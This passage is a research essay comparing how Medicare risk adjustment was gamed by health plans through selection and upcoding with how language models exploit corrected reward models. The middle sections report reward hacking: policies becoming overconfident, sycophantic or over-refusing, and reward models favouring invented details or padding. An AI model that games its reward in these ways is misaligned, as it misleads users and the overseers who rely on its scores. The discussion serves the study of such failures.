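After the reform, people who joined had higher risk scores than earlier joiners, closing about a third of the gap with people who stayed. Their costs were no higher than those of earlier joiners, and so fell by $1,218 relative to what their scores predicted. The plans could not have produced the higher scores by recording more diagnoses, because the scores came from records made before people joined.

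The new risk score predicted the costs of people who joined before 2004 to within $172, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Checking the formula on that group would have found nothing wrong, because the error appeared only among people who joined once the formula was in use. A developer who checks a corrected reward only on fixed test data could miss a problem in the same way.

The estimates are imprecise because so few people joined plans. The $1,218 fall has a standard error of $604, so the true change could be close to zero or as large as $2,400. Other data support the finding that joiners did not become more expensive. In more than eight million hospital records from twelve states, patients in private plans had charges about $1,500 lower than other Medicare patients before 2004, and the gap hardly changed afterwards.

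It was harder to tell whether overpayments had fallen, because Medicare raised its payments to all plans while introducing the formula. Brown and colleagues used deaths as a stand-in for costs, since the survey recorded deaths in both private plans and traditional Medicare. Among people with the same risk score under the formula in force at the time, members of private plans were 0.3 percentage points less likely to die in a given year than people in traditional Medicare before the reform, and 0.9 points less likely after it. The researchers converted this change into an extra overpayment of $317 per member per year, though the change was only weakly significant.

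Brown and colleagues' other estimate depended on several assumptions about how payments would have grown without the reform. It suggested that overpayments rose by $1,500 to $2,000 for people who joined after 2003 and fell by $700 for the larger group who had joined earlier. In the abstract of a 2011 version of the paper, they reported that overpayments had risen. In the 2014 abstract, they reported only that there was no evidence of a net fall, which fits the uncertainty in these estimates better.

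### How a plan can attract cheaper patients

A few very expensive patients pull up the average cost, so most people cost less than a formula predicts. Brown and colleagues calculated that this was true of 77 per cent of people under both the old formula and the new one, although the reform changed which people they were.

Plans could look for these people using characteristics the formula left out, such as ethnicity and income. Under the old formula, Medicare paid an average of about $1,200 more per Hispanic person than that person's care cost. Under the new formula, it paid an average of $3,500 more than the cost of care for each Hispanic person with a history of heart failure. Insurers could find such differences in their claims data and aim their advertising accordingly.

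One disease category combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer. Most women in it had breast cancer and most men had prostate cancer, which costs about $1,900 a year more to treat than breast cancer. After the reform, women in this category became more likely to join private plans, but men did not. Brown and colleagues then divided each of the ten most common disease categories by sex. People in the groups that the new formula overpriced joined plans more often after 2003, but not before. This is the most direct evidence that enrolment followed the formula's errors, although the researchers did not observe how the plans attracted these people.

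A plan can also encourage costly members to leave. Park, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Service-level Selection*, studied copayments, the fees members pay when they use a service. An earlier index had ranked services by how much a plan would gain from restricting them. A service ranks high if people can foresee needing it and its users tend to be unprofitable.

Park and colleagues compared copayments in 2001–2003 with those in 2007–2009, after adjusting for inflation. Copayments rose most for services near the top of the index. The average copayment more than tripled for an ambulance and doubled for home health care, but fell by 15 per cent for outpatient X-rays. Before the reform, members who left for traditional Medicare had cost about $1,400 more than members with the same risk score who stayed. After the reform, the difference was nearly $5,000. Park and colleagues estimate that plans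 saved $5.2 billion over three years because these members left.

The savings estimate is uncertain because the later sample contained only 131 people who left. Medicare had also begun to restrict when members could leave, so those who still left may have had more pressing medical needs. The copayment comparison is weak for a different reason. The average number of plans rose from 481 to 2,843 between the two periods, so some of the change in copayments may reflect the arrival of new plans rather than decisions by existing ones.

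### Did selection shrink?

Other researchers concluded that the reform had worked. *New Risk-Adjustment System Was Associated With Reduced Favorable Selection In Medicare Advantage* (McWilliams, Hsu and Newhouse, 2012) found that most differences between people in private plans and traditional Medicare narrowed substantially between 2001–2003 and 2006–2007. The share of people who described their health as fair or poor was over 20 per cent lower in private plans in the first period, but only 5 per cent lower in the second.

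This is consistent with the finding that plans began to enroll people with higher risk scores. The disagreement is about whether members cost less than their scores predicted. Newhouse, Price and colleagues (2014), in *How Much Favorable Selection Is Left in Medicare Advantage?*, repeated that part of the analysis using the claims of a fifth of the people in traditional Medicare. Their sample included about 25,000 people who joined plans at the end of 2001 and 160,000 who joined at the end of 2005. They left out people who also had Medicaid (the public programme for people with low incomes), people in institutions and people who had first qualified through disability. New types of plan had opened for some of these groups at about the same time as the reform.

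In 2001 and 2002, people about to join a plan cost an average of $284 less than people with the same risk score who did not join. The gap widened in 2003–2005, as Brown and colleagues had found, but averaged only $320 in 2006–2010. Newhouse and colleagues doubt that plans caused the temporary increase. The old formula still determined much of the payment in those years, so a plan could lose money on a seriously ill patient even if the patient's care was unusually cheap for that illness.

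They also measured how much less joiners cost than other people of the same age and sex, a comparison close to how Medicare set payments before the reform. The gap was $1,964 in 2001–2002, and the gap that mattered for payment was $320 once the new formula was fully in place. By this measure, most of the old selection problem had disappeared.

The result is hard to reconcile with the evidence from deaths, which suggested that the formula used after 2004 left more selection uncorrected than the old one had. This may be partly because age predicts death much better than it predicts spending. Adjusting for the old risk score removed about three quarters of the difference in death rates between private plans and traditional Medicare in the survey data, but adjusting for age and sex removed none of the difference in spending in the claims data. The mortality test therefore probably makes the old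 formula look more accurate than it was.

The evidence from claims is stronger because the sample is much larger and it measures spending directly. It does not show how much of the improvement came from the new formula, because a second reform also changed when members could leave a plan. Before 2006, they could leave at the end of any month if they wanted treatment from a doctor outside the plan's network. Newhouse and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of the two reforms. They disclosed that Newhouse was a director of the insurer Aetna and that Hsu had consulted for Kaiser Permanente, which sells Medicare Advantage plans.

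Brown and colleagues offer another explanation for a later fall in selection. Medicare may have reduced it partly by overpaying for everyone, because generous payments give a plan less reason to choose its members carefully. If Medicare raised the adjusted payments in the three-type example by 20 per cent, the plan would earn 3.4 by attracting type B, but 4.8 by accepting one person of each type, since it would then have no selection costs. Before accounting for selection, Medicare's payments to plans averaged 104 per cent of the cost of traditional Medicare in 2001–2003, 108 per cent in 2004–2006 and 113 to 114 per cent in 2007–2009. Plan membership grew by 63 per cent between 2006 and 2010.

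### How large favourable selection is now

MedPAC estimated in March 2026 that Medicare will pay private plans $76 billion more in 2026 than their members would cost in traditional Medicare. It attributed $57 billion of the excess, equal to 11 per cent of that cost, to favourable selection. Its estimate of the effect of selection was between 9 and 11 per cent for each year from 2015 to 2023, even though the share of people in private plans grew.

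MedPAC takes people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan and compares their spending in the year before the move with what their risk scores predicted. It then estimates how the difference changes as people age, die or leave, and extends the result to members who spent too little time in traditional Medicare to be measured. For 2023, it estimated that plan members would have cost 91 per cent of the predicted amount, so payments were about 10 per cent too high (100/91 ≈ 1.10).

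Extending the findings to other members is the most contested step, because only about a third of plan members made a move that researchers can study in this way. Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*, compared the two groups of members directly by pricing plan members' recorded services at traditional Medicare's rates. They estimated that selection raised payments by 4.9 to 5.8 per cent in 2020–2022, compared with 8.2 to 8.8 per cent when they tried to reproduce MedPAC's method.

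All the researchers on that study work for Humana, an insurer that sells these plans. Their result would have been 2.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher without the adjustments they made for geography and type of plan. They also cite a University of Southern California estimate of 14.4 per cent, which is well above MedPAC's. The size of the effect is uncertain, but even the lowest of these estimates implies a substantial overpayment.

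None of these figures measures how much plans deliberately select their members. MedPAC defines favourable selection as the extent to which members would cost less than predicted even if the plan did nothing to manage their care. People who use less care than others in similar health may also mind a plan's restricted choice of doctors less. Newhouse and colleagues found that people with more diagnoses saw more doctors, which gives them a reason to stay in traditional Medicare whatever the plans do. They also describe one insurer whose profit margins varied by 160 percentage points across 48 disease groups, yet its mix of patients was almost the same as traditional Medicare's. The $57 billion measures how far the formula overestimates the costs of the people who join, and an unknown part of it would exist even if no plan had responded to the 2004 reform.

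## Language models that move to another spurious feature

Health plans responded to the 2004 formula by changing whom they enrolled. Correcting a reward model may similarly move a language model to an off-target feature, a spurious feature that the correction doesn't address. If true reward then fails to rise, Lamparth and colleagues call the outcome bias substitution. They propose a mechanism that requires only two features, and they report a case in which a length penalty made a small language model overconfident and less accurate.

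### A worked example with length and confidence

Suppose every answer has a length and a level of confidence, both measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. Across the starting policy's answers the two are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The reward is

r = a × length + b × confidence,

and neither feature makes an answer better. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β). For a normal distribution and a linear reward, this shifts the averages and leaves the variances and the correlation alone. The averages become

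mean length = (a + ρb)/β and mean confidence = (b + ρa)/β,

and the KL divergence from the starting policy is (a² + b² + 2ρab)/(2β²).

Let a = 1, b = 0.5, β = 1 and ρ = −0.6, so that long answers tend to be hesitant. Training raises average length to 0.7 and lowers average confidence to −0.1, even though the reward increases with confidence. If the developer then removes the length term by setting a to zero, average length falls to −0.3 and average confidence rises to 0.5.

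Longer answers were less confident, so the reward for length counteracted the reward for confidence. Removing the length reward therefore raises average confidence by −ρa/β, which is 0.6 here.

The correction also frees some of the KL budget, which limits how far the policy may move from its starting point. The divergence falls from 0.325 with the original reward to 0.125 with the corrected one. If the developer lowers β to 0.62 to let the policy move as far as before, the movement that used to go toward length goes toward confidence instead, with average confidence reaching 0.81 and average length −0.48.

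The table gives average length and average confidence, in that order, for three correlations.

| Correlation | Original reward | Length term removed, same β | Length term removed, same KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.7, −0.1 | −0.3, 0.5 | −0.48, 0.81 |
| 0 | 1.0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 1.12 |
| +0.6 | 1.3, 1.1 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.82, 1.36 |

If length and confidence are uncorrelated, the reward for length was not holding confidence down, so correcting for length raises confidence only if the policy can use the KL divergence this frees. If they are positively correlated, the reward for length also raised confidence. At the same β, the correction therefore lowers both features, and confidence falls from 1.1 to 0.5. At the same KL divergence as before the correction, confidence still rises, to 1.36.

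The effect of a correction therefore depends on how the training procedure limits the policy's movement. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, so N alone determines how far the selected answers differ from the average draw, and a correction always frees the budget for other features. In the example with four draws, the correction raises average confidence from −0.13 to 1.03 when the correlation is −0.6, and from 0.83 to 1.03 when it is +0.6. GRPO keeps β fixed, but its original version also divides each group's scores by their spread, which partly scales a flatter reward back up.

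A negative correlation between length and confidence is probably more realistic than a positive one. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which language models hedged, qualified and elaborated more when they were unsure of an answer.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the model with GRPO on general requests from the UltraFeedback data set. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five in which Fein and colleagues had found a bias against hedging. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. For each value of λ, they trained four policies with different random seeds for 600 steps, with β set to 0.02.

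They then measured the length of the policies' answers to new requests and gave the policies three other tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions. TriviaQA consists of open questions, and the policies had to state the probability that each of their answers was right. In the sycophancy test, the user challenged an answer, and the researchers counted how often the policy abandoned a correct one.

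The table shows averages over the four seeds, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The row for telling right from wrong gives the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one. A value of 50 per cent would mean that stated confidence gave no information about whether an answer was correct.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
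| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 (59–62) | 61 (59–63) | 62 (60–63) |
| Stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 (78–82) | 82 (80–83) | 84 (82–85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 (53–58) | 52 (47–57) | 41 (29–52) |
| Telling right from wrong (%) | 71 | 72 (71–74) | 71 (67–74) | 65 (62–69) |
| Correct answers abandoned (%) | 65 | 58 (52–64) | 65 (59–70) | 60 (54–66) |

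With the stronger penalty, answers were 34 tokens shorter than with no penalty. Stated confidence was four points higher, accuracy on TriviaQA was 15 points lower, and confidence predicted correctness less well. MMLU accuracy held steady, and sycophancy did not clearly change. The policies trained without a penalty stayed close to the starting model on confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage, rather than training on this reward model alone.

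Overconfidence, the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy, was 24 points without a penalty and 43 points with the stronger one. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points. The size of that fall in accuracy is uncertain. The reported interval runs from 29 to 52 per cent, much wider than the margin of about three points either way that a sample of 1,000 questions gives a single run, so the four runs must have differed considerably.

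### Exploitation or a side effect of brevity?

Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as bias substitution. Reward models give higher scores to confident answers, and hedges take up tokens, so a policy under a length penalty can both raise its score and reduce its penalty by dropping hedges. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether the reward depended more on confidence in the trained policies' own answers.

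In the two-feature example, removing the length term at a fixed β changes average confidence by −ρa/β, which does not depend on b, the reward for confidence. Even if b were zero, the correction would raise average confidence by 0.6, from −0.6 to 0, because shorter answers are more confident on average in the starting policy. The example therefore suggests caution in treating a rise in confidence after a length penalty as evidence of exploitation, since one would expect the rise either way.

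Similarly, the loss of accuracy may be closer to overcorrection than to bias substitution. Lamparth and colleagues' version of the example has a third feature, the true quality of the answer. Removing the length term changes average quality by −σa/β, where σ is the correlation between length and quality. With σ at 0.3, quality falls by 0.3 regardless of what happens to confidence. In the experiment, too, the penalty may have removed something useful that came with longer answers and separately made the policies more confident.

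Other research supports the idea that shortening alone can do this. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues on two corrections for length, including the two-headed design used in ODIN. Both corrections more than doubled the reward model's failures on prompts for which annotators preferred the longer answer. The steady MMLU score does not rule out such a loss, because MMLU answers are single letters and cannot get shorter. The researchers also did not measure whether the penalised policies refused more questions.

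The penalty's strength also matters. Training without a penalty lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, from 192 to 204. The weaker penalty brought them down to 188, with no clear change in confidence or accuracy. The stronger one brought them down to 170, well below the starting length. So the clear damage appeared when the penalty did more than cancel the growth in length and created a new preference for short answers. Lamparth and colleagues regard the weaker setting as an intermediate stage of the same effect, which four seeds were too few to confirm. This is possible, since accuracy at that setting was already four points lower, but the interval also includes no change.

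To separate the explanations, someone could repeat the training after removing the hedging direction from the reward model, as Fein and colleagues did, so that confidence no longer earned a higher score. If stated confidence rose just as much, brevity would be the cause. Counting hedges in the answers to ordinary requests would also help, because the reward model scored those answers during training, whereas the stated probabilities come from a separate trivia test.

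The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that a length penalty can have this side effect, but not how common it is. Another policy might exploit a different feature. In an independent audit cited by Lamparth and colleagues, 10 of 17 candidate attributes raised the same reward model's score but lowered the rating of a stronger AI judge. These 10 included triple spaces between words and invented supporting details.

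### Shorter answers and sycophancy

A length penalty could also increase sycophancy if agreeable answers tend to be short. Lamparth and colleagues looked for this correlation in 14,375 answers from eight language models. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault, so an answer that sided with the poster was probably sycophantic.

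An AI judge labelled 39 per cent of the answers as endorsing what the post's author did. After adjustment for the model and the post, those answers were 124.5 characters (about twenty words) shorter than the rest, with an interval from 109 to 140 characters. This is probably because explaining to someone why they were wrong takes longer than reassuring them. The pattern held in six of the eight models when each was analysed separately.

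A second measure of sycophancy gave a different result. The same models were also asked separately whether the author of each post was at fault. When they cleared the author, their open-ended answers were only 15 characters shorter, and the interval just includes zero. These verdicts agreed with the endorsement labels on 72 per cent of answers. The endorsement label is more relevant because it describes the text whose length the researchers measured, but the correlation depends on how one defines sycophancy.

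Evidence from reward hacking suggests the opposite. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes policies that learned to exploit a reward model through sycophancy or long answers. By the end of training, exploitative answers made up 26 per cent of outputs in the sycophancy task and 40 per cent in the length task. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the two exploits produced nearly the same activations in the reward model, and a policy trained to use one also used the other more.

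If padding and flattery are positively correlated, a length penalty at a fixed β should reduce both. In ordinary answers to the Reddit posts the correlation is negative, so a penalty should make endorsement more common. The sign evidently depends on the answers a policy is producing at the time, so a developer could not determine it once from a fixed data set. In the GRPO experiment, where the penalty might have pushed sycophancy either way, the measured rate went from 58 to 65 to 60 per cent as the penalty rose. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the starting model was already too sycophantic to get much worse, but a rate of 65 per cent could still rise considerably.

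### Exploits that survive a length penalty

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) also tests a fixed length penalty, using a different reward model and three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred still declined late in training. The remaining problem was that the policies were too cautious and refused requests they should have answered.

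This shows that a length penalty doesn't prevent reward hacking, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty moved the hacking elsewhere. The refusals appear as examples, without a count from a policy trained on the uncorrected reward. They may have been just as common there, in which case the penalty left an existing problem in place. Only a comparison of the two policies can show whether refusals increased.

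The policies became too cautious, whereas the penalised Llama became too confident. Both results may well be real, since the reward models and training procedures differed. But a claim that exploitation moves to a correlated feature is hard to test if nobody can predict which feature that will be.

### Corrections without a visible shift

Several experiments have found better answers after a correction. Lamparth and colleagues ran one using the length correction that removes a direction from the reward model's activations. A one-billion-parameter Llama wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of the five reward models in Fein and colleagues' study selected the best one, with and without the correction.

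On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the answers chosen after the correction beat those chosen before it for four of the five reward models, with win rates of 51.5 to 54.4 per cent according to an AI judge whose verdicts were adjusted for length. The win rate for the fifth, the AllenAI model, was 46.2 per cent. On school mathematics questions, the correction raised the share of correct choices from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent for DeBERTa, the oldest reward model, and changed it by no more than 0.2 percentage points for the others.

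This is a fairly demanding test because, once the known bias is corrected, best-of-N can select entirely for whatever the reward still favours. If the answers had become much more confident and much less accurate, the mathematics scores should have fallen. However, the researchers did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the chosen answers, so selection could have shifted somewhat towards either one alongside the improvement. Local regression did less well in the same test, improving answers on AlpacaEval for two reward models, worsening them for two, and making no clear difference for the fifth.

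Longer training has also produced favourable results. The reward edits by Liu and colleagues made two language models less sycophantic with little or no loss of quality. These edits covered several attributes at once, which left the policy fewer obvious features to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite results in which ODIN produced better policies at the same answer length.

The results of these studies may differ from those of the GRPO length-penalty experiment because the corrections work differently. A per-token penalty keeps rewarding brevity however short the answers get, while removing a length direction or a length head only takes away an existing preference. In the two-feature example, the penalty corresponds to a negative value of a, and removal corresponds to a value of zero. With the correlation at −0.6 and β at 1, confidence averages 0.5 when a is zero and 1.1 when a is −1. No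 one has yet tested this explanation by comparing the two kinds of correction on the same policy while measuring confidence.

There is more evidence from fixed test data, but it is weaker on this question. Shinoda and colleagues, for instance, reduced reward models' reliance on word overlap and exclamation marks without lowering their overall accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier general test of reward models. They did not train a policy on the edited rewards, so their results cannot show whether one would have moved to another spurious feature.

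### The same problem in image classifiers

Researchers had documented a similar effect in computer vision before anyone looked for it in reward models. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested whether classifiers could distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture showed a car against a city or country background, with a city or country object beside it. In the training pictures, 95 per cent of city cars had a city background and 95 per cent had a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appeared with country backgrounds and objects at the same rates. A classifier could therefore label most of the training pictures correctly from the background or the object alone.

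Li and colleagues tested four published corrections that use labels for a misleading clue. Most of them reweight or resample the training pictures. They applied each correction with labels for the background, for the object or for both. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate a classifier was when a clue pointed to the wrong class than on pictures like those in training. The three middle rows are averages over the four corrections.

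| Correction | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background only | 2.6 | 26.0 | 44.1 |
| Object only | 36.7 | 1.0 | 54.5 |
| Background and object | 7.1 | 3.0 | 16.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Correcting for one clue increased reliance on the other in all eight cases, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. This is clearer evidence of a shift than any experiment on language models has produced. But correction still helped when both clues were misleading: all eight corrected classifiers did better than an ordinary one, with accuracies of 31 to 70 per cent compared with about 29 per cent.

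The shift disappeared when the correction covered both clues, but accuracy on pictures like those in training fell from about 98 per cent to between 71 and 92 per cent. Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' method, avoided most of that loss, with an accuracy of 97 per cent. For each clue, it trains a separate output layer on pictures in which that clue has been altered. It also trains a classifier that sets the weight given to each layer. The developer must know which clues are misleading but does not need to label them in every picture.

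The effect was much smaller in ordinary photographs. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard collection, carry a Chinese watermark, and classifiers learn to associate the watermark with cartons. Adding it to every test picture lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy by 25.4 points. After Li and colleagues trained the classifier to rely less on texture, the drop was 25.9 points. The watermark also raised accuracy on cartons, by 30 points before this training and 36 points after, but ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the difference is three pictures.

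Retraining a reward model is the closest parallel to correcting a classifier. A corrected classifier learns new weights for its features, and if the background no longer predicts the answer, the object is the next best predictor. A reward model retrained on data without a length bias could come to rely on confident tone for the same reason. In the two-feature example, by contrast, the reward's weight on confidence stays fixed and only the policy changes. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a study of image classifiers and similar models, reports that there was still no theory of when correcting one shortcut strengthens another, and that real corrections only ever cover some of the shortcuts in the data.

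### Reports from deployed models

Two developers have described something similar in models they released. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2 partly on scores that an AI critic gave to open-ended answers, following written rules. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report, explains that some of these rules were meant to stop flattery and self-promotion. They prohibited opening an answer with a compliment to the user or the question, and explaining why the answer was good.

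According to the report, the rules may have the side effect of favouring answers that "appear confident and assertive", even on ambiguous or subjective questions. The report attributes this to the ban on self-assessment, which also covered disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and to another rule that asked for a single clear answer when the user wanted a recommendation. As a result, the model might sometimes overstate its certainty.

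This warning comes from people who knew the system well, but they report no measurements of the effect. The effect also arises more directly than in the two-feature example, because the rules themselves penalised hedging and a policy that stopped hedging was following them. Moonshot could in principle remove this side effect by rewriting the rule to permit honest expressions of doubt, and the report mentions finer treatment of uncertainty as possible future work.

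The other case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that the ratings had probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

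This closely resembles the lost counterweight in the example. One part of the reward had been restraining a spurious feature, and a change made for other reasons reduced that part's influence. The episode supports the view that the parts of a reward can hold one another in check, and that altering one can expose a fault in another. However, OpenAI was adding a signal rather than correcting a known bias, so this is not a case of a bias correction causing the trouble. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

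## Recording more diagnoses to raise the adjustment

A health plan can also profit from the correction itself, because the plan reports the diagnoses that raise its payment. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2015) describes how paying more for sick members gives a plan less reason to avoid them but more reason to make its members look sick.

### From the chart to the payment

A 73-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and heart failure visits his doctor. The doctor takes notes, and billing staff translate them into diagnosis codes on a claim to the insurer. If the doctor wrote only "diabetes", the staff enter the code for diabetes. If the doctor also linked the diabetes to the patient's kidney damage, the staff can enter the code for diabetes with complications. The insurer sends the year's codes to Medicare, which uses them to set the insurer's payment for the following year.

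In the years that Geruso and Layton studied, a diagnosis of diabetes with acute complications added about $3,400 a year to a plan's payment, the average extra cost of such patients in traditional Medicare. A plan that gives the same diagnosis to milder cases collects the full $3,400 for patients who cost less.

Insurers can look for diagnoses themselves rather than wait for a doctor to record them. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), an explainer from a health policy research organisation, describes two ways they do this. In a health risk assessment, the plan asks members about their health, often offering a reward for taking part. In a chart review, the plan searches medical records for conditions missing from the claims, sometimes with AI tools. KFF found that chart reviews raised the payment for one member in six. According to Arnold Ventures (2026), a foundation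 that funds health policy research, MedPAC traced about half of the difference in diagnosis recording between private plans and traditional Medicare to these two practices.

KFF works out what a plan would receive for the 73-year-old under the 2026 formula, if it receives $12,000 for a member with an average score. His age and sex contribute 0.396 to his risk score, and diabetes with chronic complications contributes 0.166. Heart failure, with a further amount for having both diseases, brings the total to 1.034. Medicare divides this by 1.067 to keep the average score at one, then takes off 5.9 per cent because plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does:

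1.034 / 1.067 × (1 − 0.059) = 0.912.

The plan receives $10,943. If a chart review then finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, which adds 0.186, the total rises to 1.220 and the payment to $12,911. The plan receives nearly $2,000 more, although he is no sicker than before the review.

### Separating recording from selection

A plan's members may have high risk scores because they are unusually ill or because their records are unusually full. A simple comparison with traditional Medicare cannot separate these explanations. Earlier researchers had compared how fast scores grew in each programme, but Geruso and Layton point out that this comparison can also mislead if the health of the people who join plans changes.

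They solved this by looking at the average score of everyone in a county, in either programme. If a plan attracts the healthiest people, the average falls in the plan and rises in traditional Medicare, but the county still contains the same people. The county's average changes only if people receive different scores after they switch.

Write m for the share of the county's Medicare population in private plans. Let R be the average score these people would have if they were all in traditional Medicare, and let d be the average amount that plan membership adds to a member's score. Then

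county average = R + m × d.

R does not depend on who joins, so the slope of the county average against m is d. Suppose R is 1 and plans add 0.064 to each member's score. The county average is then 1.0064 when a tenth of people are in plans and 1.0128 when a fifth are, whether the plans attract healthy or sick people.

Geruso and Layton were able to estimate this slope because plan membership began to grow rapidly in 2006, and much faster in some counties than in others. A county's average score rose by 0.64 points when the plans' share rose by ten percentage points. This implies that plans gave their members scores about 6.4 per cent higher in the first year than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. By the second year, the difference may have reached 8.7 per cent.

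The method would fail if people in a county happened to get sicker just as plans were growing there. The payment rules provide a way to check for this, because Medicare calculates each year's score from the previous year's diagnoses. A plan's recording can therefore affect new members' scores only from the year after they join, so the county average should respond to plan growth with a delay.

Geruso and Layton also calculate that 39 per cent of people would have to develop diabetes to raise the average score by 6.4 per cent. This comparison makes their argument look a little stronger than it is, because it corresponds to a whole county moving into private plans. For a ten-point rise in membership, about 4 per cent of people would have to develop diabetes, which is still a lot of new cases in a year.

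A separate test followed people in Massachusetts as they turned 65 and entered Medicare. Before then, those who would later choose a private plan and those who would choose traditional Medicare had similar commercial insurance, and the difference between the two groups' scores was stable. After they entered Medicare, the private-plan group's scores jumped relative to the other group's. The effect was about as large as in the county data, although this test did not depend on trends in plan membership.

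Plans owned by doctors or hospitals gave their members scores 16 per cent higher than traditional Medicare would have, nearly three times the increase in plans they did not own. Geruso and Layton explain this by the insurer's dependence on doctors, who decide what goes into the record. A doctor paid per visit gains nothing from recording another diagnosis. An insurer can pay doctors according to the codes they assign, but getting the codes is probably cheaper when the doctors and the insurer belong to the same firm. A plan's ability to exploit the adjustment therefore depends on its control over what doctors record.

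Geruso and Layton estimate the cost at $10.2 billion a year, or about $650 per member, not counting the reduction that Medicare began to apply to plans' scores in 2010. They compare this with the extra $317 per member that Brown and colleagues attributed to selection after the 2004 reform. The $317 estimate was imprecise, but manipulation of the adjustment may well have cost Medicare more than the change in who enrolled. The manipulation also helped plans grow, because they could spend the extra money on benefits that attract members. Geruso and Layton use other researchers' estimates of how people respond to such benefits to calculate that private plans would have had 17 to 33 per cent fewer members without the manipulation.

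### When every diagnosis is true

Geruso and Layton use "upcoding" for everything from extra diagnostic services that patients value to fraud. MedPAC uses the term "coding intensity", which does not imply wrongdoing. Neither the county data nor the national estimates show how many of the extra diagnoses are false.

Some of the recorded diagnoses are wrong. Federal auditors examined one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan and found that both often exaggerated how ill their members were. The resulting overpayments came to almost $180 million over two years, according to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026).

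Other diagnoses are correct, but a doctor in traditional Medicare would have left them out. That programme mostly pays for services, so doctors need to record only the conditions that justify the service they are billing for. For example, the record of a visit for a broken wrist may not mention that the patient is obese.

An invented example shows how a formula based on incomplete records overpays a plan that keeps complete ones. Suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare cost $8,000 each, plus $4,500 for each of the 20 who have a certain disease. Doctors record the disease in only ten of them. The ten people with a recorded diagnosis cost $12,500 each. The other 90 cost an average of $8,500, because ten of them have the disease but no record of it. Medicare therefore sets a base payment of $8,500 and adds $4,000 for the diagnosis. Payments for these 100 people total $890,000, which is exactly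 what they cost.

A private plan now enrols 100 people just like them and records the disease in all 20. It receives

100 × $8,500 + 20 × $4,000 = $930,000

for people who would cost $890,000 in traditional Medicare. Every diagnosis is true, yet Medicare overpays by $400 per member. The base payment already includes part of the cost of the unrecorded disease, and the plan collects for that disease again when it records it.

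MedPAC also holds that the extra diagnoses make the payment too high, whatever the reasons for them. But incomplete records in traditional Medicare cannot explain why plans differ so much from one another, since MedPAC compares them all with the same programme. It estimated that in 2024 eight insurers had scores more than 20 per cent above those of comparable people in traditional Medicare, while 16 per cent of members were in plans where the difference was smaller than Medicare's 5.9 per cent reduction. Some plans evidently put much more effort into finding diagnoses than others, whether or not the diagnoses are accurate.

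### Death rates and recorded illness

Hospitals can improve a risk-adjusted death rate in a similar way. A common measure is

100 × actual deaths / expected deaths.

A hospital with 90 deaths and 100 expected deaths scores 90. If its staff record more illness and expected deaths rise to 110, it scores 82 with the same 90 deaths.

New York State published death rates for heart surgery, and Green and Wintfeld reported in 1995 that recorded risk factors rose after publication began. This rise is suspicious but ambiguous, because patients may really have been sicker, or surgeons may have started recording risks they had previously ignored. Surgeons could also improve their results by avoiding dangerous cases. Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample*, cite a survey of the state's heart surgeons as evidence that publication led surgeons to refuse to operate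 on high-risk patients.

Qiu and colleagues looked for another kind of manipulation, in which hospitals keep patients alive until just past a 30-day deadline. They examined 1.7 million surgical admissions to 158 American hospitals in 2010 and 2011, and found no hospital where deaths rose significantly after day 30.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The test appears to have compared five daily death rates with the next five at each hospital. With so few rates, even the most extreme result would occur by chance about once in 126 comparisons, and the researchers counted only results rarer than about one in 3,400, so the test could not have flagged any hospital. The survival curve for all the hospitals combined is better evidence, and it shows no sudden drop after day 30. Neither result is evidence about whether hospitals exaggerate how ill their patients are.

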